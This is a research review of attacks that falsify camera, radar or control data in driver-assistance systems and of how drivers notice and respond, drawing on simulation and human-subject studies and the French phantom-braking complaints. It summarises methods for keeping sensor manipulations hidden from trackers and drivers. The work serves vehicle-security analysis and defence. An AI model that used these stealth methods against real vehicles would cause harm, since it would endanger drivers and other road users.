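Automatic emergency braking (AEB) could change the first result. The attacker stops falsifying the readings after frame 107, and the driver starts to brake 25 frames later, when the time to collision is just under one second. By then, an AEB system would have received true readings for more than a second and might well have started to brake. To prevent that, an attacker would have to falsify the readings for longer.

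The camera data were also unusually clean. The distances came from the simulator's depth map, which gives the distance to whatever appears at each point of the image, rather than from software that estimates distance from an ordinary picture. Ma and colleagues then removed outliers and filled in missing camera readings using the complete recording. A moving car cannot do this because it does not yet have the later readings. With a noisier camera, small false readings might be easier to hide, but the filter might also give the camera less weight.

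Another simplification is that every false reading is automatically assigned to the lead car's track. The MathWorks example includes a step that matches readings to tracks, and its alert rule uses the nearest confirmed track in the lane. If a false camera reading failed to match, the radar could still maintain a correct track of the lead car, and the light might then turn red on time.

Ma and colleagues recorded the readings without any braking and calculated the effect of the driver's response afterward. This is a problem for the second scenario because once the equipped car brakes, the lead car pulls away from it faster. By frame 139, the lead car's relative velocity would be about 4 meters per second instead of 1, and the radar would measure this correctly. The attacker would then need larger false readings to keep the light red. The first scenario does not have this problem because its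 target interval ends before the driver brakes.

A later study, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), tested attacks on automated cars that share sensor data with one another, using simulations in which the car responds to the false data. Making a neighboring vehicle seem to enter the lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads. Making a stopped vehicle seem out of the way delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases. False data that look effective in a recording may therefore have less effect once the car responds.

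The study's timing is based on the light returning to its true color as soon as the false readings stop. This simplification probably makes the attack look weaker than it is, because the filter's errors take several frames to fade. The real warning could therefore come even later in the first scenario, and the false one could last longer in the second.

### Later attacks with fewer assumptions

*Stochastic MPC Based Attacks on Object Tracking in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sinha and Farhood, 2023) extends the method most directly. Sinha and Farhood considered the original assumptions about the attacker too strong and criticized the method for leaving out the matching step. Their attacker still knows the filter's noise settings but cannot see the equipped car's readings or estimates, and must measure the lead car with separate sensors. Each false reading also contains a random error. The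 attacker plans the false readings to stay close to the filter's predictions, so that the tracker continues to match them to the lead car.

The attack was tested on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, traveling at 30 meters per second behind a lead car at 25. With a cap of 9, falsifying the distances and velocities from both sensors caused a collision. Falsifying only the camera's data had the least effect. Even with a cap of 15, the gap fell only about a third below the safe distance, and the cars did not collide.

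That is compatible with the earlier study, in which false camera readings were enough, because adaptive cruise control keeps adjusting the car's speed. An attack on it has to work for several seconds, while a warning only has to be wrong for half a second. The caps in the two studies are also consistent. In the warning study, a cap of 14 gave no green lights and a cap of 16 gave only four. Both results suggest that moderate camera errors cannot fully hide a large closing speed when the radar is correct and the filter gives the radar as much weight as the camera, as it does in the car that Sinha and Farhood modeled. Neither study tested the smaller error that would only keep the light yellow.

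In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) included automatic emergency braking (AEB), which the warning study lacked. They altered the camera images used by OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, and their simulated driver responded 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible anomaly. The attack caused a collision in 82.6% of 1,000 runs when AEB was off or relied on the same altered images. When AEB had its own unaltered camera, the rate fell to 48.7%. It stayed that high because the car's speed and distance changed gradually, so AEB activated too late to stop in time.

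In those runs the car was accelerating toward the lead car by itself, so the percentages do not apply to FCW. They do suggest that an independent AEB system would prevent some, but not all, of the crashes that a missed warning would otherwise cause.

An attacker may also need less knowledge than Ma and colleagues assumed. ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, planned an attack on simulated lane keeping without any information about the filter. Their attacker records normal readings, learns to predict the next one, and adds a false amount small enough to resemble ordinary prediction error. The car ended up 1.25 meters off course, past the 0.9 meters needed to leave its lane, and stayed outside the lane for about nine seconds. Seven automatic monitors, each set to a false alarm rate of 1%, raised alarms at most 2.4%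 of the time during the attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the system did about as well.

It is uncertain whether the same approach would work against a collision warning. In the lane-keeping simulation, only one sensor measured the car's position in the lane, and the attacker controlled that sensor. An FCW system with radar also measures the lead car's distance and velocity independently of the camera, so an attacker who falsifies only the camera data has to overcome the radar measurements.

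## How a driver in the loop changes the threat model

A driver in the loop changes most of what a threat model has to specify, starting with what counts as a successful attack. An attack on lane keeping succeeds once the car leaves its lane. Even if the tracker accepts every false reading, an attack on a warning system succeeds only when the driver brakes too late or for no reason.

### Success is a wrong action by the driver

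Engineers often judge a tracker by its average error, which can be a poor guide to whether a warning comes in time. In an invented example, two trackers follow the same lead car for five seconds while the gap shrinks steadily from 70 to 20 meters. The first places the car 20 meters too far away for the first two seconds and is exact after that. The second is exact except for half a second around the moment when the warning light should turn red, when it places the car 2 meters too far away. The first tracker's average error is 8 meters, and the second's is 0.2 meters.

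The larger error has no effect on the driver. The actual gap is at least 50 meters during those two seconds, and at this closing speed the light turns red at 24.8 meters, so it stays yellow with or without the error. The smaller error delays the red light by 0.2 seconds, so the driver in the opening case hits the lead car. A security test that reports only average error would make the tracker with the larger, harmless error look forty times worse.

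The same false readings can also succeed with one driver and fail with another. Let $R$ be a driver's reaction time, $R_{\max}$ the longest reaction time that avoids a crash when the warning is on time, and $D$ the delay that the attacker causes. The attack changes the outcome only if

$$R_{\max} - D < R \leq R_{\max}$$

The attack changes the outcome only for drivers who react fast enough to avoid the crash with a timely warning but not with a late one. In the opening case, $R_{\max}$ is about 1.38 seconds, and the planned attack delayed the warning by half a second. With the invented spread of reaction times used earlier, 35% of drivers would crash without the attack and 81% with it, so the attack changes the outcome for a little under half of them. A delay of 0.2 seconds would change it for about 17%. These figures assume that everyone brakes at 0.4g and that nobody looks up before the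 light turns red.

The success rate of an attack that relies on the driver's response applies only to a particular group of drivers. Ma and colleagues reported how many warning lights showed the color the attacker wanted, which measures the attack's effect on the tracker and the alert rule. The crash depended on how the one driver they modeled responded to those lights.

### Braking without access to the brakes

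An attacker who can only falsify camera readings in a warning-only car can still cause hard braking, because a false alert can make the driver press the pedal. The driver can brake harder than some assistance systems are allowed to. OpenPilot, the open-source driver assistance software, limits its own braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, according to *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022). No software limit applies to the driver's own braking, and a frightened driver on a dry road can reach nearly 8. Security analysts commonly rank attackers by the components they can reach, which makes this attacker look like a minor threat.

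A driver in the loop makes an attack less reliable. Drivers ignore many alerts, especially ones that seem random, so an attacker who needs a particular driver to brake at a particular moment may well fail.

An attacker can also cause braking by making drivers take over from an automated system. In *The Disbanding Attack*, Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues simulated platoons, which are groups of automated vehicles that follow one another closely. The vehicles traveled at 31 meters per second (69 mph) with gaps of about five meters. The attacker disrupts the sensors of one platoon, and its drivers take over and brake, as they should. That platoon avoids a collision, but the vehicles behind it have to cope with the sudden braking.

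In a line of 20 platoons with ten vehicles each, the researchers disrupted only the first. Five platoons back, every vehicle stopped for almost 30 seconds, and the whole line needed ten minutes to recover. When they disrupted every other platoon at 30-second intervals, 55% of the vehicles in the platoons they had not attacked collided.

All the simulated vehicles had a collision-avoidance function, but it did not always prevent collisions because real brakes respond with a short lag, and at that speed a car covers five meters in about a sixth of a second. In runs with up to ten platoons, the attack caused collisions whenever the lag was longer than 0.1 seconds. The researchers also ran a smaller test with nine wheeled robots in three platoons. After they disrupted the first platoon, the robots in the last one slowed suddenly and one stopped.

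Al-Hashimi and colleagues say that earlier security research on platoons had not explored how an attacker could exploit the human element. But they model their own drivers with a standard car-following formula that decides how each one accelerates and brakes, so no driver freezes or stamps on the pedal in panic. The result also depends on gaps between cars that are far shorter than most people leave. It still shows that a driver's correct response can be what the attacker wants, which is a difficulty for any safety design that hands control to the driver whenever something looks wrong.

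Sometimes the attacker can influence a driver without touching that driver's car at all. Groza, in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, considers a car whose brake lights come on late, so that the driver behind reacts late. The model has a line of cars heading for an obstacle, each with the same speed $v$ and the same gap $b$ to the next. Each driver starts to brake a time $\delta$ after the driver in front. The number of cars that collide, $\lambda$, is at most

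$$\lambda < \frac{v^2 / (2\mu g)}{b - v\delta}$$

The number of cars that collide is roughly the braking distance, with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.7, divided by the part of each gap left over after the driver reacts. This is because each car further back has that much more room to stop. At 130 km/h (81 mph), with two-second gaps and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, about five cars collide. If the brake lights come on 0.4 seconds late, about 26 collide, because the delay and the reaction together use up 1.9 seconds of each two-second gap.

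The model probably exaggerates the effect of lost reaction time, since each driver responds only to the car directly in front and nobody notices the obstacle or the wreckage further ahead. Still, in dense traffic, giving every driver a few tenths of a second less to react can matter more than making one of them brake hard.

### Hiding from the car and from the driver

The car's automatic checks and the driver have different information, so a manipulation that is well hidden from one can be obvious to the other. The examples in the table come from reasoning rather than from tests.

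| Manipulation | Car's automatic checks | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Camera distance is slightly too long, so the warning comes late | Could find a disagreement with the radar, if the system compares them | Has nothing on the display to notice, and must look up to see the danger |
| Red light on an open road | May find every reading plausible | Can see that the road is clear |
| Printed pattern on the lead car | Receive only the camera's measurements, which may look normal | Can see the pattern but may not realize what it is for |
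| Light has the wrong color for a single frame | Could record it | Has a twentieth of a second to notice it |

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to avoid detection by both the car and the driver. The attacker alters the commands that OpenPilot sends to the accelerator, brakes and steering. To pass the car's checks, they keep each false command within the software's own limits. They also keep the car's predicted speed within 10% of the cruise control's set speed to avoid alarming the driver.

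Groza suggests hiding a change by making it very slow. If the speedometer reads too low, a driver who wants to keep to the limit will unknowingly speed up. A sudden jump on the dial would be easy to notice, so the attacker raises and lowers the error along a smooth curve. In the simulation, 20 cars travel at 130 km/h for an hour while the attacker uses false speedometer readings to bring them into a closely spaced group. The car that has to catch up the most is going about 20% too fast after half an hour, so its speed rises by less than 1 km/h per minute on average.

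This idea rests on research from the 1970s, which found that people have difficulty perceiving gradual acceleration. Groza did not test it on drivers and says that how well the changes stay hidden needs further study. Drivers might still notice the speed itself, even if they miss the acceleration. A driver doing 154 km/h would be overtaking most of the traffic, and a navigation app would show the true speed. Groza leaves such apps out of the model because not every driver uses one.

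For a warning system, the equivalent would be a delay that grows by a few hundredths of a second each week. The driver would be even less able to notice the change than with a speedometer, because few people know how early their car is supposed to warn them.

### Time to hazard and reaction time

Even a manipulation that the driver notices can succeed if the danger arrives first. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a race between five moments: the attack starts ($t_a$), the car or the driver detects something ($t_d$), the driver begins to act ($t_{ex}$), the driver's action takes full effect ($t_{em}$), and the hazard occurs ($t_h$). The driver prevents the hazard only if

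$$(t_d - t_a) + (t_{ex} - t_d) + (t_{em} - t_{ex}) < t_h - t_a$$

To avoid a hazard, the driver must detect the problem, react, and brake or steer early enough for the maneuver to work before the hazard arrives. An attacker can succeed by making the hazard come sooner or by making the driver notice it later.

The late warning in the previous section is a case of the second kind. The cars would collide about 4.4 seconds after the false readings began, which is far longer than most reaction times. The driver still could not avoid the collision, because there is no sign of trouble for the first 1.9 seconds, and braking enough to match the cars' speeds would take longer than the roughly 2.5 seconds left.

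Zhou and colleagues, whose group later developed the attack on adaptive cruise control described above, tested both kinds of attack on an old version of OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator. The equipped car approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph, starting 50, 70 or 100 meters behind it. The team ran each combination of six attack types, four driving situations and three starting distances 20 times, for a total of 1,440 simulations. They timed each attack to start when the traffic situation made it most dangerous, for example making the car accelerate when it was already following too closely.

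The attacks produced a hazard in 1,201 simulations, or 83.4%. In 1,197 of those, OpenPilot gave no alert. The forward collision warning never came on, because the braking command stayed below the level that triggers it. Timing made a large difference. When the team chose the attacks' start and duration at random in 14,400 further simulations, only 39.8% produced a hazard.

In this study, a hazard is a dangerous state, such as following too closely, leaving the lane or stopping for no reason, that doesn't always end in a crash. Accidents occurred in 641 simulations, 44.5% of the total. The attacks that made the car brake caused 471 hazards and no accidents.

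The simulated driver started to act 2.5 seconds after an alert or a noticeable anomaly. Attacks that steered the car, with or without also accelerating it, produced a hazard in an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and the driver prevented none of these hazards. Even a driver who started to act after 1.2 seconds might have been too late, because the response also takes time to build up.

Acceleration attacks were slower, taking about five seconds on average to produce a hazard. That is twice the driver's reaction time, but the simulated driver prevented only one hazard because it never noticed the attacks. In a cruder version, the car accelerated at up to 2.4 meters per second squared instead of 2.0. The driver then noticed, and prevented hazards in 200 of 240 simulations.

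That difference reflects how the simulation was built more than how people drive. The simulated driver notices acceleration only above a fixed limit, and speed only when it is more than 10% over the cruise setting. The attack is designed to stay below both limits, so the simulated driver never notices it. A real driver watching the road for five seconds would also see the lead car getting closer, which the simulated driver never checks. The steering results are more convincing because they depend on how little time there was, not on the threshold the researchers chose for the driver.

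The cruder version also shows that the driver's response can be dangerous. In the 240 acceleration runs, the driver prevented hazards in 200 but created new ones in 160, for instance by stopping in the middle of a lane, where another car could hit the equipped car from behind. Without the driver, nearly every run would have ended in a hazard and an accident. The driver halved the number of accidents to 120, but 200 runs still contained a hazard.

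The study left out automatic emergency braking (AEB) and some of the checks that OpenPilot's hardware makes in a real car, so the success rates are probably too high for a car with both. The 2.5 seconds it gives the driver to react may also be too long. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of attacks on automated steering, traces that figure to California's handbook for commercial drivers, which gives 1.75 seconds to recognize a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. The handbook's figure is for braking in an ordinary car. That paper predicts that drivers will take longer when the car is steering, because they have come to rely on it. A driver with only a warning system is already steering and using the pedals, so they may react in less than 2.5 seconds, leaving the attacker less time.

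A newer study, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), varied the simulated driver's reaction time instead of holding it constant. The table gives the share of accidents the driver prevented when no other safety mechanism was active.

| Attack on | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the lead car | 53% | 55% | 55% | 40% | 43% | 42% |
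| The path the car steers | 78% | 56% | 58% | 48% | 53% | 40% |
| Both | 71% | 70% | 68% | 69% | 61% | 53% |

There were 360 simulations for each reaction time, probably 120 for each figure, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Faster drivers did better overall, most clearly against the steering attacks. The attack that changed the distance to the lead car is the closest to an attack on a warning, and against it a driver who reacted in one second still failed almost half the time. Against the steering attacks, a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented nearly half the accidents, whereas a driver with the same reaction time prevented none in the 2022 results. The attacks differ, so neither result replaces the other, but the 2022 result is clearly not a general rule.

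### When earlier alerts change later responses

The attacks described so far take a few seconds. But drivers learn from past alerts, and this may give an attacker a much slower option. Someone who caused random false alerts for several weeks could teach the driver to ignore the system or switch it off. The attacker could then stop interfering with the sensors. Eventually the driver would look away at a dangerous moment and either respond too late to a correct warning or, if the system was off, get no warning. Data recorded at the time of the resulting crash would show no interference.

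An attacker might also succeed by suppressing unnecessary alerts until the driver trusts that no alert means no danger, and then hiding a real warning.

Both claims are inferences. Experiments, including Lees and Lee's with random false alarms, show that ordinary false alarms weaken drivers' responses. None of the attack studies described so far includes an attacker who deliberately uses false alarms for this purpose, though other studies may have tested it. Such an attack would also be slow and unpredictable, so it would suit someone who wanted to make many cars slightly less safe better than someone with a particular victim.

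The way drivers adapt to a warning system matters even if no attacker tries to exploit it, because it makes separate tests of the car and the driver misleading. The following invented numbers describe three warning systems in 10,000 dangerous approaches to a car ahead. They assume that drivers look away more often when their system is more reliable. They also assume that a driver who is watching the road or gets a warning always brakes in time, and that a driver who is looking away and gets no warning always crashes.

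| Dangers the system warns of | Drivers looking away | Crashes without an attack | Crashes if an attacker hides every warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 15% | 75 | 1,500 |
| 99% | 25% | 25 | 2,500 |

Drivers using the best system have one-eighth as many ordinary crashes as drivers using the worst, but two and a half times as many of them are harmed when a warning is hidden.

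Suppose a carmaker tests the best system in two parts. Engineers find that it misses 1% of dangers. Psychologists put people in a simulator for an hour and find that 10% are looking away. That share is low because nobody has had time to get used to the system. Both measurements are correct, but combining them gives a prediction of 10 ordinary crashes, and 1,000 if an attacker hides every warning. The true numbers are 25 and 2,500.

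Better warning systems are still preferable. With these numbers, the best system would cause more crashes than the worst only if an attacker hid the warnings in more than 10% of all dangerous approaches, and attacks on that scale are hard to imagine. It is also uncertain whether drivers look away more with a reliable system, since the evidence in the section on drivers' responses is mixed. If they don't, the last column would be the same for all three systems, and the two separate tests would give the right answer.

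### Whether the driver is just another component

Control engineers might object that a driver in the loop needs no separate analysis. The driver receives information and presses a pedal after a delay. Engineers have long studied feedback loops with slow, imperfect components, and the driver could be treated as another such component.

Groza criticizes security research for treating the driver as someone who only gives commands to the car. The paper instead uses a closed loop in which the driver acts on the car, the car affects the traffic around it, and both the car and the traffic send information back to the driver. An automated driving module can take the driver's place in this loop, and Groza says the results are easy to reinterpret for that case.

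The objection is largely right for a single approach to a single lead car. The calculations for the opening case treat the driver as a fixed delay followed by steady braking and give useful answers. No special theory of human behavior is needed to see that a warning half a second late can cause a crash.

A driver is harder to model than a brake actuator, whose response an engineer can look up and expect to be much the same next month. A driver's reaction time depends on where the driver is looking, which depends on how the system has behaved for months. Drivers also have their own view of the road, which the attacker usually cannot falsify, and they decide when to use it. A model could include all of this, but someone would first have to measure it in people who have used the system long enough to form habits, using the kinds of error that an attacker would cause.

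The simulations by Zhou and colleagues treat the driver as a component in the loop, but without such measurements, the researchers chose a threshold themselves. One of their main results, that drivers fail to notice slow attacks, follows directly from that choice. Separate analysis therefore mostly needs better data about drivers under attack, and can use the same mathematics.

### An attack that looks like a fault

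Having a driver in the loop also makes it harder to work out what happened after a crash. A recent French case shows why, although it concerns automatic braking rather than warnings, and nobody involved alleges an attack.

The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* reports that eleven motorists have filed a complaint that their cars braked hard with no obstacle in sight. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (June 2026) describes the complaint as a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence. One driver says that her Ford Focus stopped abruptly from about 100 km/h (62 mph) on a motorway and veered toward the safety barrier, and that her 15-year-old son grabbed the steering wheel. The manufacturers dispute that there is a defect.

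The French transport ministry is investigating whether faulty software, badly calibrated sensors or poor system integration could be causing cars to brake unexpectedly. Technical investigations have been going on since August 2025, according to J2R Auto's *Freinage "fantôme"*. The government has also published a questionnaire to collect more reports from drivers, the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*.

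Checking the software, calibration and integration is sensible, but false data injection could produce the same braking even if all three were working correctly, because the system would be responding as designed to an obstacle that appeared in its readings. The car's records may not help either. Another driver, who is not among the eleven listed by The Connexion, says his new Cupra twice made a full emergency stop on a motorway and that nobody found a fault or a recorded event afterward.

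Owners have little chance of finding out for themselves why their car braked. In *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes*, a written question to the government in July 2025, Daubié, a member of the French parliament, complained that manufacturers usually lock the technical data behind their own tools. An owner who wants to prove a defect needs the manufacturer's cooperation or a court-ordered examination. Daubié also lists harmless things that he says can set off the brakes, including a shadow on the road, a disturbed radar and a misread sign, and an attack could easily be mistaken for any of these.

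The police may not learn the cause either. In an earlier case near Lyon, a driver's car lost its speed within three seconds on a clear, empty stretch of motorway, and another car hit it. The police asked for a technical examination, but the prosecutor's office declined, according to The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*. The driver says the office declined because nobody had died.

Investigators also have good reason to assume a fault. Daubié cites more than 1,600 complaints about unexplained braking in the United States, with no sign that attackers caused any of them. If one case in a thousand were an attack (an invented figure), an investigator who always blamed a fault would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every attack.

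One of the French plaintiffs told The Connexion that she now switches off automatic emergency braking (AEB) every time she drives her Dacia. Her reaction is understandable, and an attacker trying to undermine drivers' trust would hope for it.

In a warning-only car, driver error is a third possible explanation for a crash, besides an attack or a fault. The insurer of the woman with the Ford Focus held her responsible for her crash, even though she says the car braked by itself. A driver who hit the lead car because an attack hid the warning would be in a weaker position, because the car did nothing unusual, the driver was looking at a phone, and the law made the driver responsible for watching the road. The driver would probably accept the blame. There might be no evidence to the contrary unless the car had stored its camera and radar readings separately, so that someone could compare them.

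## What people notice and do when a car is attacked

The drivers in the French complaint noticed the braking at once because they felt it. An attack on a warning gives the driver much less to notice. Simulations can't measure how much less, because programmers decide what a simulated driver notices, so some researchers have staged attacks in front of real people. In these experiments, people overlooked many visual manipulations, and those who saw that something was wrong often did nothing.

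### Whether people see the manipulation

Some camera attacks leave visible traces, such as a printed pattern on a car or odd markings on the road. A 2020 study on using a dirty-looking road patch to mislead automated steering included an online survey of 100 drivers. The drivers imagined that the car was steering itself, looked at still images of the road from three seconds to one second before the attack would succeed, and answered for each image whether they would take over.

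Even with the most visible version of the patch, fewer than 25% would have taken over by the last image. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% would have done so 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, about the same share as for a clean patch. The researchers accepted only people who chose not to take over when the road had no patch. This screened out random answers, but also the most cautious drivers, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

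Zhou and colleagues tested whether people notice an attack on adaptive cruise control that alters the camera image. They seated 30 people in a parked car equipped with OpenPilot, showed them recorded highway videos on the car's display, and asked whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take over. More than 75% said yes when the alterations were random. With the two faintest versions of the planned attack, nobody said yes after watching the videos, and fewer than 20% did after seeing an enlarged still image.

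The same participants also saw a picture of a physical patch from earlier research, a large printed pattern on the back of a truck, and 80% said they would take over. They were stating an intention after seeing one still image in a car that wasn't moving, so it is fairer to compare the 80% with the result for enlarged still images (under 20%) than with the 0% for videos. With only 30 participants, that 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

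OpenPilot's display shows the camera image, so a driver who looks at it might see the alteration. In a car without such a display, the driver could not see this attack, however crude it was, whereas a patch on a truck is visible through any windshield.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested a more natural-looking manipulation, using stripes of sunlight within a shadow on the road that lane-detection software mistakes for painted lines. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them under 28, watched simulated driving videos and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They believed the study was about driving in different weather. In the videos with the stripes, 80% missed them on a clear day and 85% on a wet road.

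Some participants also pressed the key when there was no attack. In the clear-weather video without stripes, 14% reported something abnormal. If $h$ is the share who responded during the attack and $f$ is the share who would have responded anyway, the share who responded because of the attack is roughly

$$\frac{h - f}{1 - f} = \frac{0.20 - 0.14}{1 - 0.14} \approx 0.07$$

So the stripes themselves may have alerted only about 7% of participants. The true figure is probably a little higher, because responses to the attack counted only while the stripes were visible, while false responses counted at any point in the other video. The simulated car was moving at only 5 to 6 mph, so people had far longer to look at the road than they would at normal speed.

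### What videos and parked cars can show

These tests are better evidence that a manipulation is hard to see than that a driver would respond to it. The participants had no car to control or traffic to watch, and some were told to look for anything abnormal. If most people miss a pattern under those conditions, a driver with other things to do will probably miss it too.

The 80% for the truck patch probably overestimates how many people would act on seeing it in traffic. Saying "I would take over" is easy, but a real driver has to give up a comfortable system and may feel foolish if nothing was wrong. The question itself can also suggest that something is wrong.

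The videos also leave out the most obvious clue to a steering attack, the car starting to go the wrong way. In the shadow study, the simulator's own driving software controlled the car, so the stripes had no effect on its path and participants could notice only the stripes themselves. In a real attack, a driver who overlooked the stripes might still feel the car drifting and grab the wheel.

This omission matters less for a warning-only system, because a late warning doesn't change the car's motion. The videos may therefore be more realistic for attacks on warnings than for the steering attacks they were made to study. But they don't test drivers who are looking at a phone and won't see a pattern on the lead car, however conspicuous it is.

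### Drivers who notice and carry on

In a simulator study, noticing an attack was quite different from acting on it. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested 20 people aged 21 to 48 in a simulated Level 2 system at 55 mph. Each person made four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each drive. The participants knew they had to supervise the car, but not that the study was about security.

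| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light that blocks the view of the road | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Altered stop sign that the car ignores | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Instrument panel that keeps going dark | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights that change every two seconds | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Participants noticed the attack in 90% of the drives and stopped in 46%. In another 11%, they braked without stopping or changed lanes. They did nothing in the remaining 34 drives, and there were nine crashes.

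The response to the bright light is the most worrying result. The light hid the road for five seconds at a time while the car was heading for a pedestrian, yet seven of the 19 people who noticed the light let the car continue. Aliebrahimi suggests that they trusted the automation too much and did not consider that the light might blind the car's sensors as well as them.

The 90% figure for noticing is probably too high. Aliebrahimi tested whether people noticed by asking a multiple-choice question after each drive, with the correct answer among the options. For the stop sign, one option was a physical change to the sign. Some people may have recognized the answer only when they read it, and after the first drive, participants could expect a similar question about the next one.

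A driver can respond well to the danger without noticing the attack that caused it. Three people stopped at the altered sign without having noticed the alteration, presumably because they saw that the car was not slowing down. Across all four attacks, participants stopped in five of the eight drives in which they missed the attack and in 32 of the 72 in which they noticed it, but eight drives are too few to show that noticing made people less likely to stop.

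Aliebrahimi counts a full stop as the safest response to every attack, including the dark instrument panel, because someone has compromised the car. But a driver who keeps going when the speedometer flickers is not obviously making a mistake, since the car still steers normally and stopping on a busy road has its own risks. The two attacks that made the most people stop, the traffic lights and the bright light, presented dangers that every driver understands.

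An earlier experiment by Zhang, Petit and Roberts (2019) gave similar results. As Aliebrahimi describes it, ten people in a simulated automated car experienced a horn sounding on an empty road, a check-engine light and a loss of control. Only half pulled over for the engine light. Participants knew little about vehicle attacks and thought one was unlikely to happen to them. Even those who recognized what was happening sometimes misjudged the situation.

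### When taking over makes things worse

Drivers who do act are not always safer for it. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) describe a study in a moving simulator at Coventry University, which 37 of the 38 people recruited completed. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, so participants could do a word-search puzzle on a clipboard while it drove. One of two things went wrong during overtaking. In one condition, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays, and nothing announced the fault. In the other, a touchscreen message addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data.

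Neither the ransom message nor the turn signal failure affected how the car drove, and the car never prompted anyone to take over. Nine people took control after the ransom message and six after the turn signals failed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. One of the nine crashed about four seconds after the message appeared and would have been safer letting the car keep driving.

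The ransom message also held people's attention. After it appeared, 24 participants went back to the puzzle, compared with 32 after the turn signals failed. Ban and Jeon's *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* summarizes a related paper on distraction, in which some drivers looked at the ransom message for more than 12 seconds. At 60 mph, a car travels over 300 meters in that time. An attacker might therefore be able to make a driver miss a hazard without tampering with the collision warning.

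The missing turn signals are the closest any of these experiments came to a missed alert, because in both cases a light fails to come on. Six people took over after that failure, but only one of them reported noticing it. The others may have been uneasy about the overtaking maneuver itself. Payre and colleagues suggest that most takeovers happened because people didn't trust the situation, not because they were responding to the failure. If so, counting takeovers would greatly overstate how many people detected the fault.

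### Telling drivers that an attack is possible

Much of the problem might be that nobody expects an attack. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response to an Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattack* tested this with 50 people driving a medium-heavy truck on a real road. The study attacked the truck's instrument cluster, the panel with the speedometer and warning lights, at the same place on every drive. A control group knew nothing about an attack, a second group was told beforehand that one was possible, and a third received the same warning and basic instructions for responding.

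The uninformed drivers took an average of 30.3 seconds to react. Those who knew about the threat took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had instructions took 7.5. All the drivers with instructions stopped.

A thesis on the same experiment, *Factors influencing driver response toward an instrument cluster cyberattack*, separates professional drivers, such as truck drivers and firefighters, from people with an ordinary license. In the uninformed group, 83% of the professionals stopped (probably five of six, given the group sizes), compared with 9% of the ordinary drivers (probably one of 11). A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, even with so few drivers. Professional drivers may already have a habit of stopping when a truck's instruments fail, which would have much the same effect as the instructions.

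Ordinary drivers traveled 828 meters during the attack if they knew nothing and 224 meters if they had instructions. For professionals, the distances were 520 and 254 meters. The thesis makes clear that these figures cover the whole distance driven during the attack, including the distance traveled before the driver reacted, although the journal abstract calls them stopping distances. They are therefore a poor measure of how hard anyone braked.

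The experiment is valuable because the road and the truck were real. But the instructions probably worked better than they would in everyday driving, because participants received them just before the drive and had good reason to expect an attack. A driver who read the same advice in a manual two years earlier might respond more like someone in the control group.

Even 7.5 seconds would be much too slow for the opening case, where the driver has about 1.4 seconds after the red light. Drivers can react faster to a car that is rapidly getting closer than to a faulty instrument, so the two times aren't directly comparable. But a procedure for suspected attacks is unlikely to help when the first sign of the attack is an imminent crash.

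### Training before the drive and messages during it

*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* reports a simulator experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which Parker, Zhang and colleagues compared training and warning messages. They divided 32 people aged 18 to 26 into four groups of eight. One group had about ten minutes of training on vehicle attacks, one received messages in the car, one had both and one had neither. Everyone then experienced a siren with no emergency vehicle in sight, warning signs on the dashboard and, finally, a car that repeatedly changed lanes by itself.

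Training made people more likely to pull over. The researchers report this as a change in the odds, which are the chance of pulling over divided by the chance of not doing so. Training multiplied the odds by about 6.6, and training with messages multiplied them by about 52, with both figures converted from the regression results. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 6 to 475, so the experiment does not show that adding messages to training helped.

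Drivers who received only the messages looked at them but were not significantly more likely to pull over than drivers who received nothing. Parker and colleagues conclude that messages attract attention without necessarily changing behavior. The wording may partly explain this. The message for the siren and the dashboard signs warned only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted. Only the message about the lane changes included an instruction to slow down and prepare to pull over, so drivers who read the other message and kept going were not ignoring an instruction.

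Participants slammed on the brakes only four times in response to these attacks, all when the car was changing lanes. The siren mostly made people check their mirrors. Some pulled over, waited until the siren stopped, drove on and pulled over again when it restarted, as they would for a real ambulance.

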